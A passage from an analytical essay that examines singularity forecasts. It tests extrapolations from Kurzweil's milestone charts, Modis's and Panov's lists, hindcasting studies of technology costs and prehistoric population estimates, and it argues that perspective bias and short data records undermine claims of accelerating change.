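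Finally, an author can infer a hidden process from the curve and then use that process to predict the rest of the curve. This isn't always wrong. In 1846 astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there through a telescope. Without the telescope, their only evidence for the planet would have been the irregularities it was meant to explain. Eden writes that Adams, Kurzweil, the historian David Christian and the physicist Eric Chaisson have all tried to bring different kinds of acceleration under one law of nature. Kurzweil has separate evidence for the most recent part of his process, because engineers use computers to design better ones. For the hundreds of millions of years before that, his evidence for a single process is mostly the shape of the curve.

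Even if a single process ran through all of history, that would not settle whether a singularity is coming. Chaisson traces evolution from galaxies to airplanes using one measure, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. He expects acceleration to continue and machines to surpass people. But as Eden explains, Chaisson sees no reason to think this step is more important than earlier increases in complexity, so he rejects the idea of a rupture. He and Kurzweil agree that there is a cosmic law but disagree about whether there will be a singularity.

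Kremer and Roodman avoid this circular reasoning. Kremer starts from assumptions about food and invention that we can examine without the curve, and Roodman derives his equation from standard growth theory. They may still be wrong about the future, but only if their assumptions fail or the conditions they depend on change.

### Vinge and the process that did not matter

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls a column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, quoted in the entry *Singularity* in a historical dictionary of science fiction, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He added that this made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

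Vinge said little about how it would come and called the process "not important". Fisher and Severini conclude from this remark that he was more certain of the outcome than of any way to reach it. That can be reasonable. We can be sure that rain on a mountain will reach the sea without knowing which streams it will take, because gravity pulls water downhill on every route. Vinge could likewise ignore the details if he had a reason to expect success on every route, or on enough of them. Without such a reason, his ignorance of the process should have made him less confident of the result.

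Ten years later he gave his reasons in a paper for NASA. According to Fisher and Severini, he relied on accelerating progress, on machines that design better machines, and on competition, since nobody would want a rival to build a superhuman machine first. The excerpts in *Technological Singularity* contain a more ordinary argument. Computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for a few decades, so he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years.

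Vinge's forecast doesn't depend on the Stone Age. He extrapolated a few decades of hardware data twelve to thirty-seven years ahead, and the period he named ends in four years. In a 2001 interview that *Singularity* quotes, he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's talk of ever-faster progress. For Vinge, the fundamental cause was that technology would create something smarter than people. Acceleration would then be a consequence of such machines, and an argument that they are coming would have to be about machines. He also considered the alternative in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

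### Nordmann's grandmother

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, disputes even the first step of the argument, that technological progress is accelerating. Born in 1956, he thought he had seen less technological progress than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and during her lifetime child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. He had seen computers improve, but biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life. He attributes the steep rise in productivity charts after 1750 to capitalism, new markets and a finer division of labor, which he doesn't regard as the same as better technology.

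One of Nordmann's readers replied under his article with a long list of things that had changed people's lives since about 1957, including pagers, cargo containers, magnetic resonance imaging and online shopping. Another pointed out that his illustrated timeline depended on which inventions he had selected. The readers had a point, but the first reader's list was just as selective. The fall in child mortality is better evidence because it is a measurement. Still, it can't show that invention slowed afterward, because once most children survive, no later invention can save as many again.

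Nordmann has a better argument about Moore's law. Transistor counts kept doubling partly because chip makers adopted the doubling as their road map and spent enormous sums to stay on schedule. In Popper's terms, the industry's belief in the trend was one of the conditions that maintained it. Such a trend can be very regular, but it is no evidence for similar trends in fields where nobody has a road map or the money to follow one. Nordmann accuses believers in the singularity of applying Moore's law to biology and brain science, and calls this extrapolating an extrapolation.

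His main example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 a person could send two bits a minute to a computer by thought alone, and four years later 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that at this rate brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020, but that date doesn't follow from the figures. If the speed kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have reached about 180,000 letters a minute by 2020, more than two hundred times as fast as speech. If it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would have reached about 22 letters a minute. We can't tell from two data points which of these to expect, if either.

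Nordmann thought the prospect unrealistic because sending each bit took so much concentration. In 2023, however, research groups in California reported implants that decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. These implants picked up the brain signals that normally move the mouth and tongue, so patients only had to try to talk. The enthusiasts had been a few years too early, but Nordmann had not allowed for a change of method. Kurzweil expects this kind of replacement when a method reaches its limits, but nobody could have predicted the speed of the new method from that of the old one.

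Nordmann's other example is the "lab on a chip", which gets many measurements from a drop of blood. Some people expected it to transform medical diagnosis, but he points out that doctors already had more measurements than they could use and lacked an understanding of disease. He also explains why such forecasts meet so little resistance. An engineer who works with a physiologist and an economist has to take their claims on trust, so the joint project can promise far too much even if each of them is cautious about their own field.

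### Inevitability and metaphor

Fisher and Severini mainly criticize people who call the transformation of society by AI inevitable rather than just probable. They list three things a believer in this transformation has to show: that intelligence without biology is possible and recognizable, that history will keep following its long-run pattern, and that technology will continue to grow exponentially. Calling the outcome inevitable requires certainty about all three. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together a chance of about 51%.

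Kurzweil bases his certainty on a purpose he sees in the universe. More recent writers avoid such language, but Fisher and Severini think some of them have only hidden the idea. They quote Altman, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". They give more space to *The Coming Wave* (2023), in which Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, as if technology had its own momentum. They write that "a reified metaphor thus serves to replace an otherwise unpalatable metaphysics", meaning that Suleyman treats a figure of speech as a real force and relies on it where Kurzweil relied on a purpose in the universe.

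This objection is fair where the argument fails without the metaphor. Saying that technology "wants" to spread adds nothing to the observation that people buy useful things when prices fall. By Fisher and Severini's own account, Suleyman also cites demand, falling production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. These are real causes, and they would support a forecast even if he never mentioned technology's momentum. But people can change them, so they don't make the outcome inevitable.

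Fisher and Severini notice that belief in inevitability can help bring about the outcome. If enough companies and governments think somebody is bound to build very capable machines, each will hurry to be first. Chip makers did something similar when they kept to Moore's law. A forecast that comes true this way is still correct, but it succeeds because of what people decided to do.

Fisher and Severini overstate their case when they say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must believe that the historical process stays much the same over the long term. A person could ignore everything before 2010 and expect such machines because of how well recent ones perform. Fisher and Severini also think that disagreements about AI's future come down to questions that science may never answer. Some probably do, but mathematicians can read a machine's proofs to determine whether it can prove new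 theorems.

### Forecasts without a mechanism

Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably reply that a trend may be a useful guide even when nobody can explain it. People predicted tides and eclipses from tables long before anyone understood gravity. Researchers can check how useful a trend is by comparing projections from older data with what happened next.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started from a generalized Moore's law, in which each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. They tested it on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data up to some past date and comparing it with the later data. After they adjusted the errors for each technology's volatility and how far ahead the forecast went, errors from many technologies followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate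 both a technology's probable cost and how far wrong the forecast is likely to be.

A simplified version of their model shows how the error grows. Suppose the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock of typical size σ. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount by averaging the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast goes wrong because of τ new shocks, and also because the m old shocks distorted the average, an error that repeats in every future year. Together they give

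variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

With 30 years of data and shocks of about 10% a year, the errors look like this:

| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks (τ) | From the misjudged rate (τ²/m) | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 333 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,333 | 110 million |

New shocks cause most of the forecast error until the forecast horizon exceeds the length of the data record, after which most of the error comes from misjudging the rate. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, the shocks of neighboring years are correlated, which changes the size of the errors but not this pattern. A short record also makes it harder to estimate σ. With only five yearly changes, having to estimate σ doubles the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated σ.

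An earlier test, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, by Béla Nagy and colleagues, found that the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5% a year, according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The logarithmic error therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.3 after 20 years would be wrong by a factor of about 2.9 after 40 years and 700 after a century. Errors grow more slowly in the simplified model above, but both results imply that forecasts are good for a decade or two and nearly worthless after a few centuries.

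Nagy and colleagues also compared Moore's law with Wright's law, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law did slightly better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is what we should expect when production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law,

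cost = a × X^(−b)

where X is total past production. If X grows as e^(gt), then cost is a × e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. While production keeps growing like this, a forecaster can do well without knowing whether time or experience lowers the cost.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different predictions when conditions change. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%, and doublings have come every two years. If yearly production then levels off at about 35% of the total produced by that point, the next three doublings take about 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years. After these 20 years, Moore's law predicts that the cost will be about a tenth of what it was, while Wright's law predicts about half. Predicting what happens after a trend breaks therefore requires knowing the mechanism behind it.

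These tests justify cautious forecasts of the price of computing or solar panels for the next decade or two. They also meet Popper's demand for new instances, since the 53 technologies provide many. The results are probably a little too favorable, because people keep long records mainly of technologies that stayed in use.

The tests give little help over millennia. Adams had 60 years of data and carried his rate back a hundred thousand years, far outside the range in which a forecaster could expect a useful answer. The formula's assumptions also don't hold for Roodman, even though he has about twelve thousand years of data and looks only a few decades ahead, which makes the term τ²/m tiny. The formula assumes yearly data, a constant average rate and the same kind of shocks throughout, but Roodman has a few dozen estimates, many of them very rough, and his main claim is that the rate has changed.

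He can't test his equation as thoroughly as Farmer and Lafond tested theirs, because that would require data from many world economies and there is only one. With a single series, we can't tell whether the clustered errors in his backward tests are normal for an equation of this type or a sign that it no longer applies.

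## Whether milestone charts show acceleration

Roodman has only one world economy to study, but he can at least estimate its output. Nobody can estimate economic output for the Cambrian seas, so to extend acceleration back to the first life, Kurzweil counts landmark events and measures the time between them.

### Fifteen lists on one chart

His chart has two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. The events run from the first life through the Cambrian explosion, mammals, upright walking and stone tools to farming, writing, printing, the industrial revolution, the telephone and the computer. Old events, which were followed by long gaps, are at the top left, and recent events are at the bottom right. The points fall close to a straight line.

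Kurzweil foresaw the complaint that he had picked events to fit, so his 2005 book also plots fifteen lists from various sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter more but follow the same line. This is a good but limited reply. The museum had no stake in proving that change accelerates, yet its events cluster toward the present much as his do.

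Modis had gathered most of these data, and he describes how in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He began with 20 events from a brainstorming session with colleagues. When critics said the choice might be biased, he looked for lists by other people and ended up with 302 dates from thirteen lists. He sorted the dates into clusters and took one "canonical" milestone from each, which gave him 28 milestones that Kurzweil also plots.

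The fifteen lists are not all independent. One is Modis's own, another is his set of averages, and he supplied the exact dates for at least three more. He added his own list partly because Sagan's was the only other one that covered the twentieth century. So practically all the points for the last hundred years, which matter most to a forecast, come from Modis.

The averages also look tidier than the lists behind them. To find his clusters, Modis used time intervals that lengthen toward the past, each chosen to contain one cluster. He says he based the intervals on the data. But placing one milestone in each interval, when the intervals grow by a roughly constant factor, is enough to produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

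Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can affect whether events appear to accelerate. He compressed the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Between 570 million and 82 million years ago, his events come every 40 million years or so, about one a day. From 4,800 to 500 years ago, they come every 400 or 500 years, about one a second. Events don't accelerate within either period. The gaps shrink between the two periods, as Sagan moves from days to seconds. Modis kept the list even though he noticed this problem.

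### An example with invented events

People remember the recent past better than the distant past, and more of it survives in documents, ruins and rocks. Anyone who lists important events is therefore likely to include more from recent periods, even if such events were equally common in every period.

Suppose a writer picks one event for each factor of ten in time before the present. The events can be anything, such as a flood, a new kind of beetle or a popular song.

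| Years before the present | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 900 million |
| 100 million | 90 million |
| 10 million | 9 million |
| 1 million | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 9 |

The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes, whatever happened in history. The gap shrinks to zero as the age does, so the line ends at the writer's own date. A writer in the year 1000 could follow the same rule with different events, draw the same line and conclude that change was becoming infinitely fast in that year.

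More generally, if each event is r times as old as the next,

gap = (1 − 1/r) × age

With r = 2, each gap is half the event's age. Modis's averaged milestones come close to this: from the Big Bang to the transistor, the gap averages 53% of the event's age and is always between a third and nine-tenths. An unbiased list would look the same if history really had accelerated toward about the year 2000, so we can't use the straight line to tell bias in the list from real acceleration.

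Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, extended the line to the month before he wrote. He found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

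In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. He says he meant the graphs to show only that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, although he did title one version "Countdown to Singularity". His defense concedes that the graphs do not forecast the future, but it does not support his claim about the past, because the invented events produce the same apparent acceleration.

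### Becker's skyscraper and Lanier's deck

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker argues that Kurzweil has mistaken an effect of perspective for a trend in history. Becker borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players work backward and name a real person from each century. Most people know plenty of names from the last two centuries but have trouble before about 1500. Becker compares this to the view from a skyscraper, where nearby things look big and only a few landmarks stand out in the distance.

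Becker also finds that the biological milestones mostly lead up to humans, and that the chart includes almost no technology from outside Eurasia. The missing milestones he names include gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, the railroad and the telegraph. Modis includes gunpowder in his own list but dates it to 1325, about when Europeans began to use it and some five centuries after its invention in China.

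The omissions change the result. Modis has no milestone between the industrial revolution, which he dates to about 1775, and modern physics, around 1900. If we add the railroad, the telegraph, the germ theory and the periodic table, the average gap in that period falls from 125 years to 25. His next two gaps are 50 and 45 years, so change would seem to have slowed in the twentieth century. Kurzweil could then add antibiotics, jet aircraft and the laser, and the recent gaps would shrink again. To prevent this, we would need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on who makes the list.

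Because Modis treats all his milestones as equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one. By this rule, the milestone that combines the transistor, nuclear energy and the discovery of DNA's structure added about five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian explosion. That is hard to believe, because the Cambrian explosion established the basic body plans of animals.

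In *Postscript Re* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. Lanier showed how a pessimist could do the same with Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the time, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He didn't believe that conclusion either. He also recalled that in the 1960s, one could have drawn a curve of moral progress through American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and the movements that followed, and that this curve would, by his reckoning, have reached its singularity around 1969.

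The agreement among fifteen lists answers Lanier's suspicion that Kurzweil chose the points himself, but it doesn't answer Becker's objection. Nearly all the lists date from the same few decades, and their authors mostly wanted to explain how people like themselves came to exist. Lists written from such a similar perspective would agree that recent events look most important, even if those events only look that way because they are close.

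The lists differ where their compilers had different interests. The anthropologist Phillip Tobias, who studied human origins, named ten events between three million and one million years ago, a period in which Modis's averages have only one. Tobias's events came every 100,000 to 400,000 years for most of that time, and then the gaps lengthened to 700,000 and 390,000 years. The gaps become short only within about the last 110,000 years.

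Perspective doesn't explain all of the apparent acceleration, however. Rocks from two billion years ago contain almost nothing but microbes, so paleontologists haven't just overlooked fish and insects that old. Becker's objection means the chart can't measure how much faster change became, but the objection doesn't show that change was steady.

A blog post, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), proposes population growth as a real cause of the acceleration over the last two thousand years. It compares Modis's milestones with world population and finds roughly the ratio in its title, so more people could be enough to explain more breakthroughs. But population followed a curve that ended in 2026, and a list that favors recent events because of perspective follows one that ends around 2000. The two curves are nearly parallel over two thousand years, so the milestones would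 roughly track population even if population caused none of them. The blogger also suspects that people find fewer things interesting the further back they look, and calls this the "Special Present Fallacy".

### Korotayev, Panov and the year 2029

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of about 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War. In 2003 he turned the graph over, dividing one year by the time to the next event to get the number of events per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the same with Modis's averages and obtained

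events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This formula gives about one turning point per thousand years in 29 CE and one per century in 1829. The formula for Panov's list is almost the same, with a numerator of 1.886 and an end date of 2027. Andrey Korotayev points out that these curves are hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls them exponential, and closely resemble von Foerster's curve for world population.

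The fit to Modis's milestones has an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, but the events span more than eight powers of ten, and on such a scale large errors barely lower R². A list as long as Modis's, with each gap chosen at random from 30% to 90% of the event's age, would still score about 0.997. The 2.054 isn't surprising either, because picking one event each time the distance to the end date halves gives exactly 2.

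The end date also depends on very few events. Moving it by thirty years changes the time between it and the invention of writing by 0.6%, and the time between it and the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in ten million. Only events from the last few centuries can be used to distinguish 2029 from 2000 or 2060, and Modis chose the most recent of those events himself. Panov's date is better support because he worked independently, but he was writing at about the same time, and his last two events date from around 1950 and 1990.

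Korotayev expects 2029 to be a turning point after which the pace of change gradually falls, not a moment when technology speeds up enormously. The formula must fail by then because an infinite pace is impossible, but it can't be used to predict what comes next. There are signs that it has already failed. It implies five more milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, by which time they should be arriving about once a year. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis counts AI as the only milestone since the internet and expects the next around 2050, though this is again one person's judgment about the events of his own time.

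### Combining milestones, and what Charlemagne could have known

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer a mechanism for these curves. They assume that new things arise from combinations of old ones. Every additional element roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, so if long combinations succeed less often than short ones, each new milestone multiplies the pace by some constant factor. With M milestones so far, the pace is

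ρ = ν × e^(βM)

where ν and β are constants. Since M itself rises at the rate ρ, the chain rule gives

dρ/dt = β × ρ × ρ = βρ²

Dividing by ρ gives the percentage growth rate of the pace, βρ, which is proportional to the pace itself. This is the hyperbolic case with a feedback exponent of 1. For Modis's milestones they estimate β at 0.513, so each milestone makes the next come about 1.67 times as fast.

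This model makes sense for tools, because people build new tools from old ones. It is harder to apply to a list that includes a mass extinction and the fall of Rome, because people don't combine such events to make new ones. The paper concedes that it has no specific mechanism for these events and therefore allows every combination. A good fit also can't confirm the model if the authors' perspective would have produced the same curve.

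Bellina and colleagues get different end dates from Korotayev's. Theirs are about 2058 for Modis's milestones, with an error of 18 years, and about 2016 for Panov's, which had passed before they wrote. They attribute the differences to the fitting and the choice of endpoint. But much of the difference for Modis's milestones arises because Modis counted his dates back from about 2000, while Bellina and colleagues count them back from 2020. This puts the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970, some twenty years too late. They also show that the pace never becomes infinite if it changes in steps, from one milestone to the next. Their stepwise version predicts milestones around 2045 and 2065 and continues past the supposed singularity.

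They return to von Foerster's population curve to show how unreliable such dates are. With data up to 800 CE, they write, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years in his future, while Napoleon would have predicted one only 30 years ahead. If that were so, the predicted singularity would stay close to the forecaster's own time, as it does with the invented events. But according to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne's prediction would have come within 300 years of its own date in 2026, and Napoleon's within 30. A singularity only 300 years after Charlemagne would have required world population in 800 to grow by a third of a percent a year, about four times as fast as on the fitted curve.

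The example is therefore evidence for a real trend in population. Charlemagne would have predicted a date at least 900 years after his own time, so the curve's predicted end does not always fall soon after the forecast is made. Milestone charts would be much more convincing if they passed the same test.

### Life before Earth

Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, measure DNA, which avoids the problem of choosing events. They define an organism's genetic complexity as the length of its functional DNA, excluding repetitions, and plot it against when each major group of organisms appeared. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with complexity doubling every 376 million years. Extended back to a single base pair, one "letter" of DNA, the line reaches 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, well before Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago.

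Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and that microbes brought it to Earth. The other possibility is that evolution was faster at first. A simple bacterium has about 500,000 base pairs, and it takes 19 doublings to reach that number from one. At the later rate, 19 doublings would take 7.1 billion years. For them to fit into the 500 million years after Earth cooled, complexity would have had to double every 26 million years, about 14 times as fast.

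Some biologists think early evolution was much faster, because the first organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon answer that each new function takes a long time to develop by trial and error, and that the first organisms lacked the molecular machinery that later ones used to copy themselves. They therefore expect early evolution to have been slower, if anything.

The conclusion depends on these arguments because the line covers only groups that appeared after Earth formed. The line is extended back over a longer period than the data cover, and at that distance errors in the estimated rate dominate the result. The rate also differs between organisms. By Sharov and Gordon's figures, complexity doubled every 756 million years in bacteria and every 1,080 million in archaea, another group of microbes. At the archaeal rate, 19 doublings would take 20 billion years, longer than the universe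 has existed. Sharov and Gordon attribute the slower rates to limitations of those groups, but if so, the rate depends on the organism and is not a general law.

When a growth curve projects back to an unlikely result, the result may be real or the growth rate may have changed. Traces of life older than Earth would support Sharov and Gordon's projection, but without them a change of rate seems the simpler explanation. Sharov and Gordon's data also conflict with the milestone charts. Between the origin of life and the first mammals, the gaps between Modis's milestones shrink from 2 billion years to 71 million, a 28-fold increase in pace. Over much the same period, genetic complexity in Sharov and Gordon's data grew at a nearly constant percentage rate.

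### How to tell a trend from a point of view

Kelly's remark about Franklin suggests a test. Franklin would have found a singularity in 1800 only if he had chosen his events by their distance from himself. Suppose instead that the pace of history really does rise toward the year 2000, with one great event each time the remaining distance halves. Here is what a list from 1800 should contain after the year 1:

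| Explanation | Events on a list from 1800 |
|---|---|
| The pace really rises toward 2000 | 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 |
| Authors choose by distance from themselves | 200, 1000, 1400, 1600, 1700, 1750, 1775 |

A milestone list from 2000 would look the same whether the acceleration was real or an effect of perspective. Older encyclopedias and universal histories could distinguish the two explanations. If they include many eighteenth-century turning points that modern lists leave out, much of the acceleration is an effect of perspective. The comparison would have to allow for events such as the steam engine, whose importance became clear only later. Adams's 1909 scheme, which ends in 1921, looks like an effect of perspective, but he got that date from a formula, not from an independent list of events.

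Patent records provide another test. Patent offices register inventions at the time, so their records don't favor an author's own era the way a list of milestones chosen in hindsight can. Bellina and colleagues found that American patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that, without the rising percentage rate of a hyperbolic curve. Patents are only a rough measure of invention, though, because patent laws and the reasons for filing have changed.

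Biologists could also list milestones for lineages that don't lead to humans. If every evolutionary process speeds up, as Kurzweil claims, the milestones in the history of ferns or horseshoe crabs should get closer together toward the present too. The biologists would have to decide in advance what counts as a milestone, such as a new organ or a new way of reproducing, and apply the same standard to every period.

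## What the evidence from prehistory shows

Counting people avoids the problem of choosing milestones, because one person counts the same in every period. But nobody took a census in the Stone Age. Roodman notes in an article for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that published his projection, that ancient China and Rome held censuses, but that scholars have only rough ideas of the population at a date like 5000 BCE. Depending on how they estimate it, they may see an acceleration that never happened or miss one that did.

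### Counting people who left no records

The simplest way to estimate a prehistoric population is to make an informed guess about how many foragers or early farmers a square kilometer could feed, then multiply by the area people occupied. At one forager per 20 square kilometers, 80 million square kilometers would hold four million people, the number Kremer and Roodman use for 10,000 BCE. At one per 10 square kilometers, the estimate doubles to eight million. Foragers of recent centuries may be a poor guide to such densities, because farmers had already taken the best land. In comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano warns that scholars often let their theories of population growth inform their guesses. A curve fitted to those guesses may therefore just reproduce the theory.

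Radiocarbon dates come closer to measuring past population. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, and after they die half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years, so archaeologists can date charcoal, bones and seeds. They count the dated finds from each century and treat a rise in finds as a rise in population. But older remains have had longer to rot or wash away. If half of the surviving finds vanish every 5,000 years, a population that never grew will seem to have doubled every 5,000 years. A village that stays in one place for centuries can also leave more finds per person than a band that keeps moving, so the start of farming may look like a bigger jump in population than it was. After about 50,000 years, too little radioactive carbon remains to measure, so the method can't cover most of the Paleolithic.

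Geneticists can look further back, but they estimate "effective" population size rather than the number of people. This is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one did. When numbers fluctuate, it is close to their harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the smallest. A population of one million for nine generations and one thousand for one generation has an average size of about 900,000 and an effective size of about 9,900. Another commenter on Garfinkel's essay points out that actual and effective size can move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better farming wipes out a distant tribe and fills its land, the number of people rises while genetic variety falls.

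Genetic estimates of past population also disagree with one another. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that earlier estimates gave Europe a relatively high population density when the richer toolkits and art of the Upper Paleolithic appeared there. Later estimates, which used more of the genome, put the same transition at a low point in Europe's population.

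### Garfinkel's audit

Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the start of farming to the twentieth century, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy (a feedback exponent, B, of 1). He examined the population estimates behind Kremer's article, a long series for China, radiocarbon studies of several regions, and genetic studies. He concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book.

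Garfinkel also estimated B from population figures up to 1700, and the interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. At the lower end, each doubling of the population cuts the growth rate by 13%, and at the upper end it raises the rate by 41%. Kremer's value of 1 is far outside the interval, while zero, which means exponential growth, is inside it. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because he used a simple model of the errors and doesn't trust the data.

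In the radiocarbon studies, Garfinkel saw growth surges in particular millennia, which the researchers usually attribute to the start of intensive farming in each region. Christiano objected that the supposed turning point was different each time, and asked whether "intensive agriculture" had any fixed meaning. Garfinkel conceded that researchers might be using the term for whatever farming preceded a surge. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

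Roodman replied that Garfinkel tested the wrong number, because growth accelerates at any B above 0, not just at 1. Garfinkel accepted this. His interval includes many positive values, so the estimates for the years before 1700 neither show acceleration nor rule it out.

Roodman also wants anyone who compares curves to state what kind of errors to expect. He says that if we can explain every gap between a curve and the data as noise, even the Manhattan skyline fits the history of population. He thinks Garfinkel dismissed Kremer's regressions too quickly, because Kremer had checked whether his errors clustered, as they tend to when a model is wrong.

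Garfinkel and Roodman disagree partly because they have different aims. Garfinkel mainly wants to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution. All the rival theories are consistent with faster growth afterward, so only earlier data can distinguish between them. Roodman wants to project the curve, so he has no reason to discard the later data, which are the best available.

Another of Garfinkel's arguments against Kremer's explanation needs no ancient data. In it, the foragers of 10,000 BCE live on a much larger Earth, with as many people as there were in 2020. If discoveries get even slightly harder as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these foragers would soon have faster growth than the modern world. Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. A defender could answer that foragers without writing or ships could not share ideas across such a planet,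 but that would mean the number of people in contact matters more than the number alive.

### Christiano's sum

Christiano accepts that the data are poor but thinks that a rough calculation still tells us something. Suppose the population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before. Those years contain 10,000 / 1,700 = 5.88 periods of the same length, so total growth would have been

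5^5.88 ≈ 13,000

Kremer puts the world population at 170 million in the year 1. If it had grown 13,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, only about 13,000 people would have been alive at the start. That is far too few, because people already lived on every continent except Antarctica, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

But the exponent magnifies any error in the estimate of fivefold growth. If the population of year 0 was really twice as large, it grew only 2.5-fold by 1700, and the same calculation gives a 220-fold rise instead of a 13,000-fold one. Christiano gives the example of a doubling between year 0 and 1500, which implies roughly a hundredfold rise over the earlier 10,000 years, and he finds that much more plausible.

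Kremer's figures show how much depends on one number. He has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 610 million in 1700. If we keep both and change only the population in the year 1, we get these average growth rates:

| People in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Yearly growth, 1 to 1700 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.075% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.051% |
| 340 million | 0.044% | 0.034% |

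Growth doubled if Kremer's population estimate for the year 1 is right. If the population was 50% larger than he estimated, most of the acceleration disappears, and if it was twice as large, growth slowed down. Christiano thinks the estimate could easily be off by more than a factor of 1.5, so he provisionally agrees with Garfinkel that the evidence from these centuries can't settle the matter.

Christiano doesn't think this much weakens the case for continuous acceleration, because he measures history in doublings. In Kremer's series, population doubled about five times in the 10,000 years before the year 1 and twice more by 1700, and it has doubled nearly four times since. If a speed-up is equally likely during every doubling, the last three centuries are almost as informative as the first ten millennia, but they hardly count if it is equally likely in every year, and Garfinkel's regression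 treats the years alike. Even so, Christiano's answer to whether growth will soon take off is "maybe, maybe not", and he bases it mainly on current technology.

### Yakovenko's refit

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted new curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE and slightly faster than exponentially until about 1700. The hyperbolic curve that von Foerster applied to nineteen centuries fits only from about 1700 to 2000.

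For the period before 1700, Victor Yakovenko uses a growth rate with two parts:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

Here N is the population, T is 2,800 years and C is about 1.09 trillion person-years. (His abstract gives T as 2,080, apparently by mistake.) When N is small, the constant part dominates and the population doubles about every 1,900 years. The second part, which rises with population, equals the constant part at 390 million people, which the curve reaches in 1191. So the equation does contain feedback, but it was too weak to matter much for most of the farming era. If continued, the curve would give a population of only about 0.8 billion today and wouldn't become infinite until the year 3130.

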